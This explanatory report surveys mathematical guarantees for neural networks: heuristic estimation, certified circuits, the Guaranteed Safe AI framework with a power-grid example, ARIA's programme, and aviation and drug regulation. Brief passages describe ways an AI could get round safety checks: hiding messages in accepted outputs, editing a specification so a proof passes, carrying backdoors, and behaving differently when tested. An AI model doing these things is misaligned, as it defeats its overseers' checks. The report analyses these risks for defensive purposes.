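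Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution and a network computes y = ReLU(x) × ReLU(−x). Each factor averages about 0.40, so a heuristic argument that treats them as independent estimates the average of y as 0.16. The estimate drops to 0 once we notice that the two factors are never positive together. New information can overturn a heuristic argument in this way, but not a valid proof. Accepting this risk lets a heuristic argument assume, without proof, that a hundred small errors mostly cancel.

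ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, describes a whole distribution of inputs by its mean, its variance and finer measures of its shape, and carries that description through the network layer by layer without running any individual input. Its advantage is clearest for rare events. Suppose one unit adds up many independent, normally distributed inputs, so that its total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network does something dangerous when the total exceeds 5. It can be calculated from the weights alone that this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, whereas random sampling would need millions of runs to see it once. This calculation is exact because a sum of independent normal variables is normal, but after a layer of ReLUs the description is only approximate.

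According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation refocused in 2025 on the concrete goal of estimating network outputs better than random sampling does. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* explains the principle as follows: an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. The same talk reports that methods with access to the weights beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. These methods differ from the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from sampled questions.

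The main result so far appeared in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which studies networks of simple layers with many units per layer and randomly chosen weights. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the estimates significantly outperform sampling for these networks, and the researchers also showed that they could estimate low probabilities. ARC has since started a public contest to improve the algorithms.

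A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no dangerous tendencies to detect. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the approach can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when high precision is needed. The approach also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for photographs or text. For trained networks, the researchers expect to need access to the training process to identify the relevant structure. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* describes one way to use that access, in which a string of hints for the estimator is learned during training, using no more computation than the training itself.

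If these problems can be solved, ARC would like to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that this requires a mathematical function, possibly a slow and impractical one, that scores the model's outputs or their effects on the world. Writing that function raises the specification problem again. The estimator must also stay accurate during training. Otherwise, training might find weights that lower the estimate without making catastrophes less frequent.

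### Circuits with guarantees

Three papers from 2026 attach guarantees to circuits, but they guarantee different things.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in small neighbourhoods around chosen images. They join a copy of the circuit to the network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove the bound. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

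For comparison, they ran the same search using tests on sampled inputs instead of the proof. The table gives the average circuit sizes and the share of the tested circuits that matched the network throughout the region.

| Images | Components in tested circuit | Tested circuits that held | Components in proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
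| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

More than half of the tested circuits failed on images almost identical to those used to find them, which is a good reason to distrust circuits checked only on samples. The proved circuits all hold on such images by construction. They are only slightly larger than the tested circuits, but they took longer to find than the tested ones, which took less than half a second. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit keeps working whatever values the other components take, as long as inputs from a stated region could produce those values. The usual method, which sets the other components to zero or to their averages, gave circuits with this property in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases. All of these networks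 are small image classifiers.

Even a perfect match does not show which mechanism the network uses. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and its output always equals x₂. One component copies x₂, so it is a perfect circuit by itself. Another component copies x₁, and a third computes x₁ XOR x₂. Combining these two with XOR also gives x₂, so they form a second perfect circuit. The two circuits share no components, and removing any component from either circuit would break it.

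Adding or removing a few examples can change the circuit that a search method finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by applying smoothing to the examples. The method runs the search 1,000 times, each time deleting each example with probability 0.6, and keeps a component if, with 99.9 per cent confidence, more than 95 per cent of such runs would include it.

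Suppose someone then replaces one example. In 60 per cent of runs the replaced example would have been deleted anyway, so the result is the same. In the other 40 per cent the new example could make the search drop the component every time, so the component's share could fall from 95 to 55 per cent at worst, which is still a majority. If two examples change, both are deleted in only 36 per cent of runs and the share could fall to 31 per cent, so the default settings cover only one change. Deleting more examples in each run extends the guarantee to as many as 59 changes, but requires a larger set of examples. Anani and colleagues state that the decision to include a component cannot change within these limits. However, the calculation shows only that the component keeps its majority, so a new run could still leave it out if its share fell below 95 per cent.

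This guarantee covers only the stability of the search method, and a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would meet it. Anani and colleagues also report that their circuits are more accurate, but some of that evidence suggests that the circuits don't reproduce the network's behaviour. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent. A circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour would make the network's mistakes too. Each circuit was built for one category and tested only on images from that category, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The results for GPT-2 small are more convincing. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58 per cent fewer connections.

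*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) guarantees only an average score. The researcher specifies the inputs and interventions the claim covers, samples from both, and calculates limits on that average. The limits remain valid even if the researcher checks the results after every test and stops as soon as they look good. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow this, because someone who keeps checking will sometimes stop when the results look good by chance. In the simplest version, this protection widens the interval after 2,000 tests from ±0.03 to ±0.07. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary narrows it to about ±0.005.

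Asiaee applied this to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by altering a prompt, restoring the normal values of selected heads, and measuring how much of the normal logit difference returned. With 13 heads, 102 tests were enough to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the average recovery was at least 90 per cent, and with three heads, 110 were enough. The choice of interventions can matter much more than the number of tests. In a digit classifier, a simplified network that kept half the units in one layer agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

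### Which assumptions remain

In randomised smoothing, the program draws the noise itself, so its samples are independent and distribution shift does not affect them. A certificate for a photograph of a snow-covered sign is as reliable as any other, even if no sign like it appeared in testing. Smoothing also avoids most of the rounding problems that affect verifiers, because the theorem holds for any function f, including one that rounds. Only the noise and the final calculation have to be accurate. But a classifier's certified accuracy is an average over test images, and it can be lower in a snowy city. Like other guarantees of robustness, a smoothing certificate also does not establish that the label is correct.

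Compact proofs remove the main assumption behind circuit explanations, which is that the explanation leaves out nothing important. If something important is missing, the proof guarantees a lower accuracy, but the guarantee still holds. Compact proofs still need a task with a definable right answer and a known distribution of inputs. Both are easy to state for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but neither is for one that should give helpful and honest answers to the public's questions. Heuristic arguments have the same requirements and also give up soundness, so their conclusions can be false. For example, an estimate of one catastrophe in a billion uses could be far too low because nobody noticed that two parts of the network tend to fail together.

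The guarantees for circuits mostly replace assumptions about sampling. Hadad and colleagues no longer have to assume that a circuit behaves the same between the tested inputs as it does on them, but the verifier still limits the size of the networks they can check. Asiaee points out that the method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't settle whether the explanation captures the network's real causal structure. For example, if the stated interventions change only one head at a time, no number of tests will reveal the interactions that Kadu and colleagues showed to be hard or impossible to detect this way.

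The kind of quantity the proof takes from measurement also matters. Smoothing needs a probability, and statistical theory limits how wrong an estimate of a probability is likely to be. Zhang and Wang proved a limit on the error of attribution patching that depends on how sharply the network's curvature can change along the path of the patch. No finite number of measurements can guarantee a limit on that sharpness, because the curvature may jump between the measured points. Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path, and the actual error exceeded the resulting limit in 18 per cent of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model.

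## The case for requiring a proof before powerful AI is deployed

Some researchers argue that nobody should deploy the most powerful AI systems without a mathematical guarantee of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass strict safety certification, and that some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, and that experimental tests alone cannot provide it. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

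### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Most proofs about networks, including those for ACAS Xu, do not include a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to be conservative where possible.

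In the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, the world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less demanding. Developers can use a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. They have the same choice for the specification, so people who cannot agree on one definition of harm could require the system to satisfy several. The strongest verifier proves that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation. An even weaker one estimates that limit, with a proof that the estimate would converge to the correct value given enough computing time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, places proved limits at levels 8 to 9 of the framework's scale for verifiers and converging estimates at levels 6 to 7.

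### A controller for a power grid

Suppose a neural network controls a large battery that keeps a power grid's frequency close to 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the power stations supply, and rises when they use less. The grid's operator prefers the network to a simple controller because the network wears the battery out more slowly.

The specification requires a less than 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the frequency moves more than 0.5 hertz from 50 hertz.

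The world model, which is much simpler than a real grid, describes what happens each second. Let x be the difference between the current frequency and 50 hertz. The controller orders a correction u, and the battery delivers between 80 and 100 per cent of it. Ordinary changes in demand then move the frequency by up to 0.1 hertz in either direction. If a power station or a large factory suddenly disconnects, the frequency moves by up to 0.3 hertz more. The chance of a disconnection in any given second is at most one in a million, or about one every 12 days.

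The model assigns a probability to disconnections but not to the share that the battery delivers, so the guarantee has to hold for every share from 80 to 100 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

As with the drone, a short program checks each order u before the battery receives it. The program accepts u only if x + u and x + 0.8u are both within 0.1 of zero. Otherwise it sends u = −x.

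The certificate is a proof of the invariant that x stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose x is in that range now. If the program accepts the network's order, the correction leaves a difference of at most 0.1, whatever share the battery delivers. If the program orders −x instead, the battery removes at least 80 per cent of the difference, which also leaves at most 0.1. Demand adds at most 0.1 and a disconnection at most 0.3, so x is still in the range a second later.

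The invariant can therefore fail only if two disconnections happen in the same second. If disconnections are independent, the chance of that in any given second is at most about one in a trillion. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the frequency would leave the permitted range at most about once in 30,000 years, which is well within the specification. An outside engineer can check this argument without trusting the network or the company that trained it.

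A real grid has many generators and power lines that affect one another, and nobody could guess its invariant by hand. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British government research programme, acknowledges that a direct proof that a network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible. It suggests training a second network to act as the certificate, like the learned barrier certificates in the 2026 verification contest. Finding such a certificate can take an enormous search, but checking it takes much less computation.

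### From a possible guarantee to a required one

The argument for requiring developers to prove that a powerful AI is safe before they deploy it has four premises. First, some failures of powerful AI would be unacceptable even once. Second, tests cannot show that these failures are rare enough when the system is more capable than its testers. Third, a proof can show this. Fourth, people can build the world models and specifications that the proof needs.

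Few people would reject the first step for a catastrophe that killed millions. But "unacceptable even once" cannot mean zero probability, because no aircraft or nuclear plant meets that standard. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, as the grid's specification does. The first step therefore supports a strict numerical limit, which developers might be able to meet without proving failure impossible.

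The case for the second step is strong, because extremely rare failures take too long to test for and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that OpenAI's staff and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Powerful AI is also likely to create situations that have never occurred before, so distribution shift is likely.

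Dalrymple and colleagues still see a use for experiments. If two components fail independently, each at most once in 1,000 uses, engineers can conclude that both will fail together at most once in a million uses. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability might one day support similar calculations about the parts of a single model. They also cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers add generous safety margins and their calculations are only as good as their measurements of the strength of steel.

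One of the advocates' arguments against testing also counts against some proofs. An attacker could give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the input that triggers it. But if no feasible procedure can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, no feasible verifier can prove that the clean one is clean, because such a proof would distinguish them. The grid's program avoids this problem because it checks each order regardless of how the network produced it.

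The third step also depends on which guarantee the developer offers. The argument requires a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. A converging estimate is much less useful because, as *In response to critiques* concedes, the calculation may have missed a whole type of failure by the time someone stops it. Testers have the same problem when they have not yet found the input that causes a disaster.

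NIST uses Vassilev's theorem about guardrails to argue for constant monitoring and updating. The theorem does not undermine the grid's program, which has to check only a single number and handles every possible value correctly. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI also recommend monitoring after deployment, so requiring a proof is compatible with NIST's policy.

### Dickson's objections

The last step has attracted the most criticism. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that researchers will not be able to prove strong guarantees about the physical world, at least in the near future. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that the computer would keep running if a transistor was faulty.

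*In response to critiques* accepts that every guarantee is about a model of the real system, but argues that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. If the model's range of behaviour includes everything the real system can do, a proof about the model also holds for the real system.

This is a good answer when people can measure the range, but a wider range makes the specification harder to meet. If the grid's battery could deliver anything from 50 to 100 per cent of an order, no controller could keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz in every case the model allows. Engineers would have to find a more reliable battery, measure this one more carefully or accept a weaker specification.

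The range may also leave something out. In the grid example, the figure of once in 30,000 years is correct only if power stations disconnect independently of each other. Suppose that 1 disconnection in 1,000 has a cause, such as a lightning strike on a shared power line, that also disconnects a second station within the same second. The grid's frequency would then leave the permitted range about once in 32 years.

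Supporters of the framework also propose a monitor that compares the real system with the world model and switches to a more cautious controller if the two differ. This would work well if the battery aged and began to deliver only 78 per cent of each order, because the monitor could detect the shortfall before it caused a failure. It would not help with the lightning strike, because the frequency would already be out of range by the time the monitor detected anything unusual.

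*In response to critiques* cites a table-tennis robot, which Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation, as evidence that rough models can be good enough. The researchers used three extra springs to approximate the hardest thing to simulate, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and the robot could beat most human players. However, nobody proved a limit on the approximation's error, and a robot that misses a ball does no harm. A simplified model can be useful, as this one was, but a safety guarantee needs a model that is never wrong in a dangerous direction.

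Dickson also expected guarantees to cover only short periods. This is less of a limitation when a backup controller can always recover. The grid's program looks only one second ahead, yet the invariant holds for as long as the model remains accurate. Looking one step ahead is not enough when the harm comes later, for example when an AI agent writes a program that somebody else will run next month.

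### Specifying harm and getting the data

Dickson's harder example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, someone would have to predict what an unfamiliar virus does to a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson notes that perhaps the most advanced cell simulation in 2022 modeled one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

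A narrower specification avoids the need for the simulation. The machine could refuse any order that contains 50 consecutive letters from the genome of a virus on an official list. That is a property of ordinary software, and engineers could prove it. But the machine would still make a dangerous virus that was not on the list, or a listed virus whose genome someone had altered every 40 letters. Biologists would have to judge how much danger remained without help from the proof.

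Misinformation is even harder, because it has no obvious equivalent of the list of viruses. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that harm is difficult to define. A specification such as "never take an action that causes a person to be harmed" requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed some, and engineers can sometimes use a definition that fits a particular setting. Ammann suggests comparing the probability of a harmful outcome with what it would be if the system did nothing. This works reasonably well for the grid battery, because engineers can estimate how the grid would behave without it. Estimating what a patient would have done without a chatbot's advice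 is much harder.

Dickson also argued that a prediction requires detailed knowledge of the starting conditions, and pointed out that a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *In response to critiques* replies that only an exact prediction needs complete data. The grid example supports this, since the program can show that the frequency will stay in range using only its current value, without data on which kettles are on. But the reply works because frequency summarises everything about the grid that matters to the specification. Nobody knows of a similar quantity for the effect of a conversation on someone's beliefs.

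Another objection is that a highly intelligent system could hide something harmful in outputs that pass every check. When the grid's frequency is exactly 50 hertz, the program accepts any correction between −0.1 and 0.1. Even if the program rounded each correction to the nearest hundredth, the network could choose among 21 values every second, enough to encode about 47 kilobytes of hidden messages a day while keeping the frequency in range. Ruling out such messages would require another specification, and someone would first have to think of the problem.

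*In response to critiques* fairly replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world. In a formal world model, those assumptions are at least written down, so a reviewer who reads that disconnections are independent can ask whether lightning could cause several at once. This is a real advantage over an informal judgement that the grid seems safe, but it is smaller when an assumption is missing because nobody thought to write it down.

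Requiring a proof would therefore be reasonable for a system like the grid controller, where people can measure what matters and a safe backup exists. No developer could currently meet the requirement for a general-purpose chatbot or agent, so it would amount to a ban. Someone convinced by the first two steps of the argument may welcome a ban, but they would then be arguing for it because of the danger, and the prospect of a proof would add little to their case.

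### ARIA's change of aim

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme, which began in 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper, a verified system that checks the AI's outputs, as the short program does for the grid.

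In May 2026 Ammann, the programme's director, published a revised thesis. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA redirected £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

This weakens the policy based on the argument for gatekeepers, though it does not refute the argument itself. A gatekeeper provides no protection against a system that somebody else deploys without one. Dalrymple and colleagues had already written that technical solutions would not be enough unless people adopted them worldwide.

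The original plan called for proofs about what a powerful AI system does, but most of the new work uses AI to write proofs about other software. An ARIA funding call, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), gives the reasoning as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". If a small, reliable checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it was honest. The call offers £20 million, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

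Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its specifications are easier to write. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that put verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The main obstacle was that the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software.

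Some of the new projects concern the software and buildings that AI runs on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes one called Keystone. Researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland plan to build a verified version of the software that receives people's queries, runs a language model and returns the answers. One chip often handles queries from several customers, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another. Engineers can define what it means to keep customers' data separate, and a proof that the software does this would hold even if all the model's answers were wrong.

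RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre design to protect AI models from theft or tampering by hostile states. The design strictly separates parts of the building's network, uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and applies formal methods. RAND thinks such a centre could be built today with established technology. For the foreseeable future, it is more realistic to prove properties of these layers than of the model itself. If a model is dangerous, a guarantee that nobody can steal it is valuable, although it does not make the model less dangerous to its authorised users.

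### What cheap proofs change

Smith (2026) observes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, a report on the Anthropic and Theorem study, that formal verification was until recently too expensive for almost everyone. Other projects also suggest that the cost is falling quickly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with ordinary consumer AI subscriptions took five weeks to build a system with verification at every layer, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Expert teams spent years on earlier verified systems such as seL4 and CompCert. The author is a specialist in formal methods, though, and does not claim that others would get the same result.

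Galois, a formal methods company, is running a trial with Math, Inc. on old C code in critical infrastructure. Galois' *High Voltage* predicts that AI could reduce the work from person-years to person-days, and the trial is meant to test whether this holds at scale.

Faster proofs do not make specifications faster to write. Suppose a project needs 10 days to write and review the specification and 100 days to prove that the software meets it. If AI cuts the proof to 1 day, the total falls from 110 days to 11, and the specification's share of the time rises from 9 to 91 per cent. The title of Mike Dodds's Galois essay, *Specifications Don't Exist*, suggests that many projects have little specification to start from.

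The specification also becomes the easiest thing to get wrong or tamper with. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that AI agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software just as easily as verified software. An agent that could edit the grid's specification might change 0.5 hertz to 5 hertz, and the proof would then succeed for a controller that causes blackouts. The paper proposes protecting the specification from the agents, trusting none of them by default and documenting every remaining assumption.

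It applies the same rule to solvers, the programs that settle large logical formulas during a proof. A solver is complicated and may have bugs, so each answer has to come with a certificate that a simpler program can check. AI agents wrote such checkers and proved them correct, and one was as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. In the software that the researchers evaluated, the proofs no longer depended on the correctness of z3, a widely used solver. Checking certificates also lets developers reward an AI agent in training for each proof that passes the check, without teaching it to exploit bugs in the solver. The agent could still learn to exploit a badly written specification.

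Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions for the same reason, and wants tools that help people examine them. One useful method would be to ask an AI system for a design that meets the specification but nobody would want. If the grid's controller could also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency close to 50 hertz by cutting off a whole city, which the specification does not forbid. An engineer who saw that design would add a requirement about supply. This search is an experiment, so failing to find a bad design does not prove that none exists. Easily produced proofs therefore make some testing unnecessary, such as running a program millions of times to look for crashes, but make experiments on specifications and world models more important.

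They help much less with the network itself, which may have no short proof to find, or with a property that nobody has defined.

Ammann's programme still depends partly on whether AI systems do what people ask. A checker can reject a false proof from an uncooperative system, but it cannot make that system produce a useful proof or point out a flaw in the specification. One of the open questions Ammann lists is whether developers should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

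Some of the remaining work is political. Engineers can calculate how often the grid's frequency will leave its range, whether once in 30,000 years or once in 32, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 per year is a choice about how much risk the public should accept, and at what cost. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set such limits, and ARIA has funded research on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Whoever sets the limit will also need a way to confirm that a proof applies to the system the company runs, without seeing all of its confidential details.

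## What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators already decide how much evidence a dangerous product needs before people may use it. An aviation authority asks whether a system meets its requirements, and accepts tests, reviews and sometimes proofs. A medicines regulator asks whether patients do better with a treatment than without it, and accepts trials even when nobody knows how the treatment works. The new laws on the most capable AI models mostly concern what the developer has done to look for danger. None of these regulators or laws requires a mathematical proof about a trained network.

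### Proof instead of tests in aircraft software

DO-178C is the standard that American and European authorities use to judge aircraft software. It sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D. They break the system's requirements down into requirements for individual functions, write code for each, and show that every stage follows from the one before. They do not have to measure a failure rate, because no feasible amount of testing could establish a rate as low as level A would need.

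Engineers mostly use tests to show that aircraft software meets its requirements. They then measure structural coverage, for example the share of statements that the tests ran. A statement that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. This cost, together with doubts about whether testing could cope with more complex software, led the industry to consider alternatives. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, now lets engineers replace some tests with formal proofs, which "might be the primary source of evidence" for many objectives.

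Airbus has used proof to check parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes down what must be true before and after each function runs, much as Hoare did for division, and a proof tool tries to prove that the code complies. According to Moy and Ledinot, this takes less effort overall than testing each function, particularly once the software needs maintenance. Dassault Aviation tried proofs on flight control software for its Falcon jets, to show that abnormal inputs could not break certain internal conditions. A tool that carries ranges of values through the code, as the simplest network verifiers do, proved about 85 per cent of these conditions, and theorem provers proved the rest.

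A proof does not run the program, so structural coverage cannot reveal what it left out. DO-333 replaces coverage with four other checks:

- Engineers have verified every requirement and justified every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- No output depends on an input that the design does not mention.
- A reviewer has looked for code that serves no requirement.

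Airbus still tests the integrated system, including its timing and hardware, because it writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language. Engineers who prove something about source code must also show that the compiler preserved it, or they can verify the compiled program directly instead. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that direct verification leaves the objectives for the program unchanged but adds one for the verification work itself.

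Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no deaths since the standard's 1992 version had been attributed to aircraft software failing to implement its requirements. That record does not cover deaths caused by wrong requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. MCAS broadly met its requirements, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

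### Learning assurance for aircraft networks

A trained network does not fit this system. The main problem is that nobody can trace a network's weights back to requirements, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing an aviation standard for machine learning. Structural coverage doesn't help either, because the program that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and almost any single test executes all of it.

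The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed learning assurance, which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished network. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adapted this into a W-shaped process in a 2020 research project. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA describes steps that would work roughly as follows for a network that reads runway signs:

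1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network must work. This might include the light, the distance, the weather and how much the camera shakes.
2. They collect data that represent those conditions and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. They train the network and check its accuracy, its stability under small changes and its robustness in bad conditions. This completes the first V.
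4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, which completes the second V.
5. They go back to confirm that the data covered the whole domain and that no check is missing.

Most of the evidence is statistical. Engineers measure the network's error rate during development and add a margin for how much worse it might do on new data. If the measured rate is 1 per cent and the margin is half a percentage point, the safety assessment uses 1.5 per cent. EASA points out that such figures are averages, so a network could meet its target error rate and still misread every sign in one rare kind of weather.

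To reduce that risk, EASA expects developers to evaluate performance across all pairs of the parameters that define the domain. Suppose there are ten parameters, each divided into five ranges. There are 1,125 pairs of ranges to cover, but nearly 10 million combinations of all ten parameters. Tests could cover every pair of conditions among snow, night and a shaking camera without ever including all three together.

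Formal methods have a small role in the concept paper. EASA calls them promising for showing robustness but "limited to local evaluations", as the certificates for individual images are. It is more definite about step 4, where it expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary to show that conversion has not damaged the network. Proof is sensible here because the specification is easy to write. The converted network must give the same outputs as the original, within a stated tolerance, so the specification doesn't have to define what a runway sign looks like.

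EASA also stated that it would not initially accept machine learning in components at the two most critical levels, A and B. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have fitted some learned systems, including a classifier for runway signs, into conventional processes up to level C, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level. A wrong instruction from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic, so their Safety Nets check every grid point instead of a sample.

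In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are not yet in force. They would also apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September the agency had not published its responses or a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present.

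The SAE and EUROCAE standard is also late. The first ballot on the draft brought about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication moved from June 2026 to the third quarter, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The draft goes only up to level C and covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration has instead started by working out the evidence for individual projects before it writes general standards.

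### Medicine without a mechanism

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that a new drug works. They don't have to explain how it works. Doctors have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and its approved label still lists the mechanism as unknown.

A controlled trial can test whether a drug works without anyone knowing how it works, because patients are assigned at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a large difference in their health afterwards comes from either the drug or chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Ablation makes a similar comparison within a single network by running it with and without a component from the same starting point, which a doctor cannot do with a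 patient.

Drug trials are much better at showing benefits than at ruling out rare harms. The international guideline ICH E1, which covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, recommends giving a new drug to about 1,500 people before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, the 3/n bound shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 500 people. For harms that take a year to appear, the bound is 3 per cent if only 100 people were treated for that long.

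Drug regulators rely on monitoring to find harms that were missed before approval. They collect reports from doctors and patients, search medical records, and can require companies to run further studies. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. Merck acted after a further trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Monitoring can limit the damage from a mistaken approval, but only if society can recover from the harm. Advocates of guaranteed safety reject that assumption for powerful AI.

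The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats AI devices similarly. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor. In a study of 900 patients at 10 clinics, the software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild damage and 89.5 per cent of those without it, according to the FDA's announcement. It therefore missed about one case in eight, which the FDA judged acceptable for a screening test. Patients with a negative result were to be retested after 12 months.

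The makers of most AI devices only have to show that a device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, and they can often do this without a new trial.

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a company may want to retrain a network every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the updated device passes the agreed tests.

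Suppose a plan for updating an eye-screening network requires 95 per cent confidence that the retrained network still finds at least 85 per cent of cases. If it finds 87.4 per cent of 200 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 92 per cent, so the update fails. The same result on 2,000 cases gives an interval from about 86 to 89 per cent, and the update passes. The plan fixes these rules in advance, so the company can't choose a more convenient test after seeing the results.

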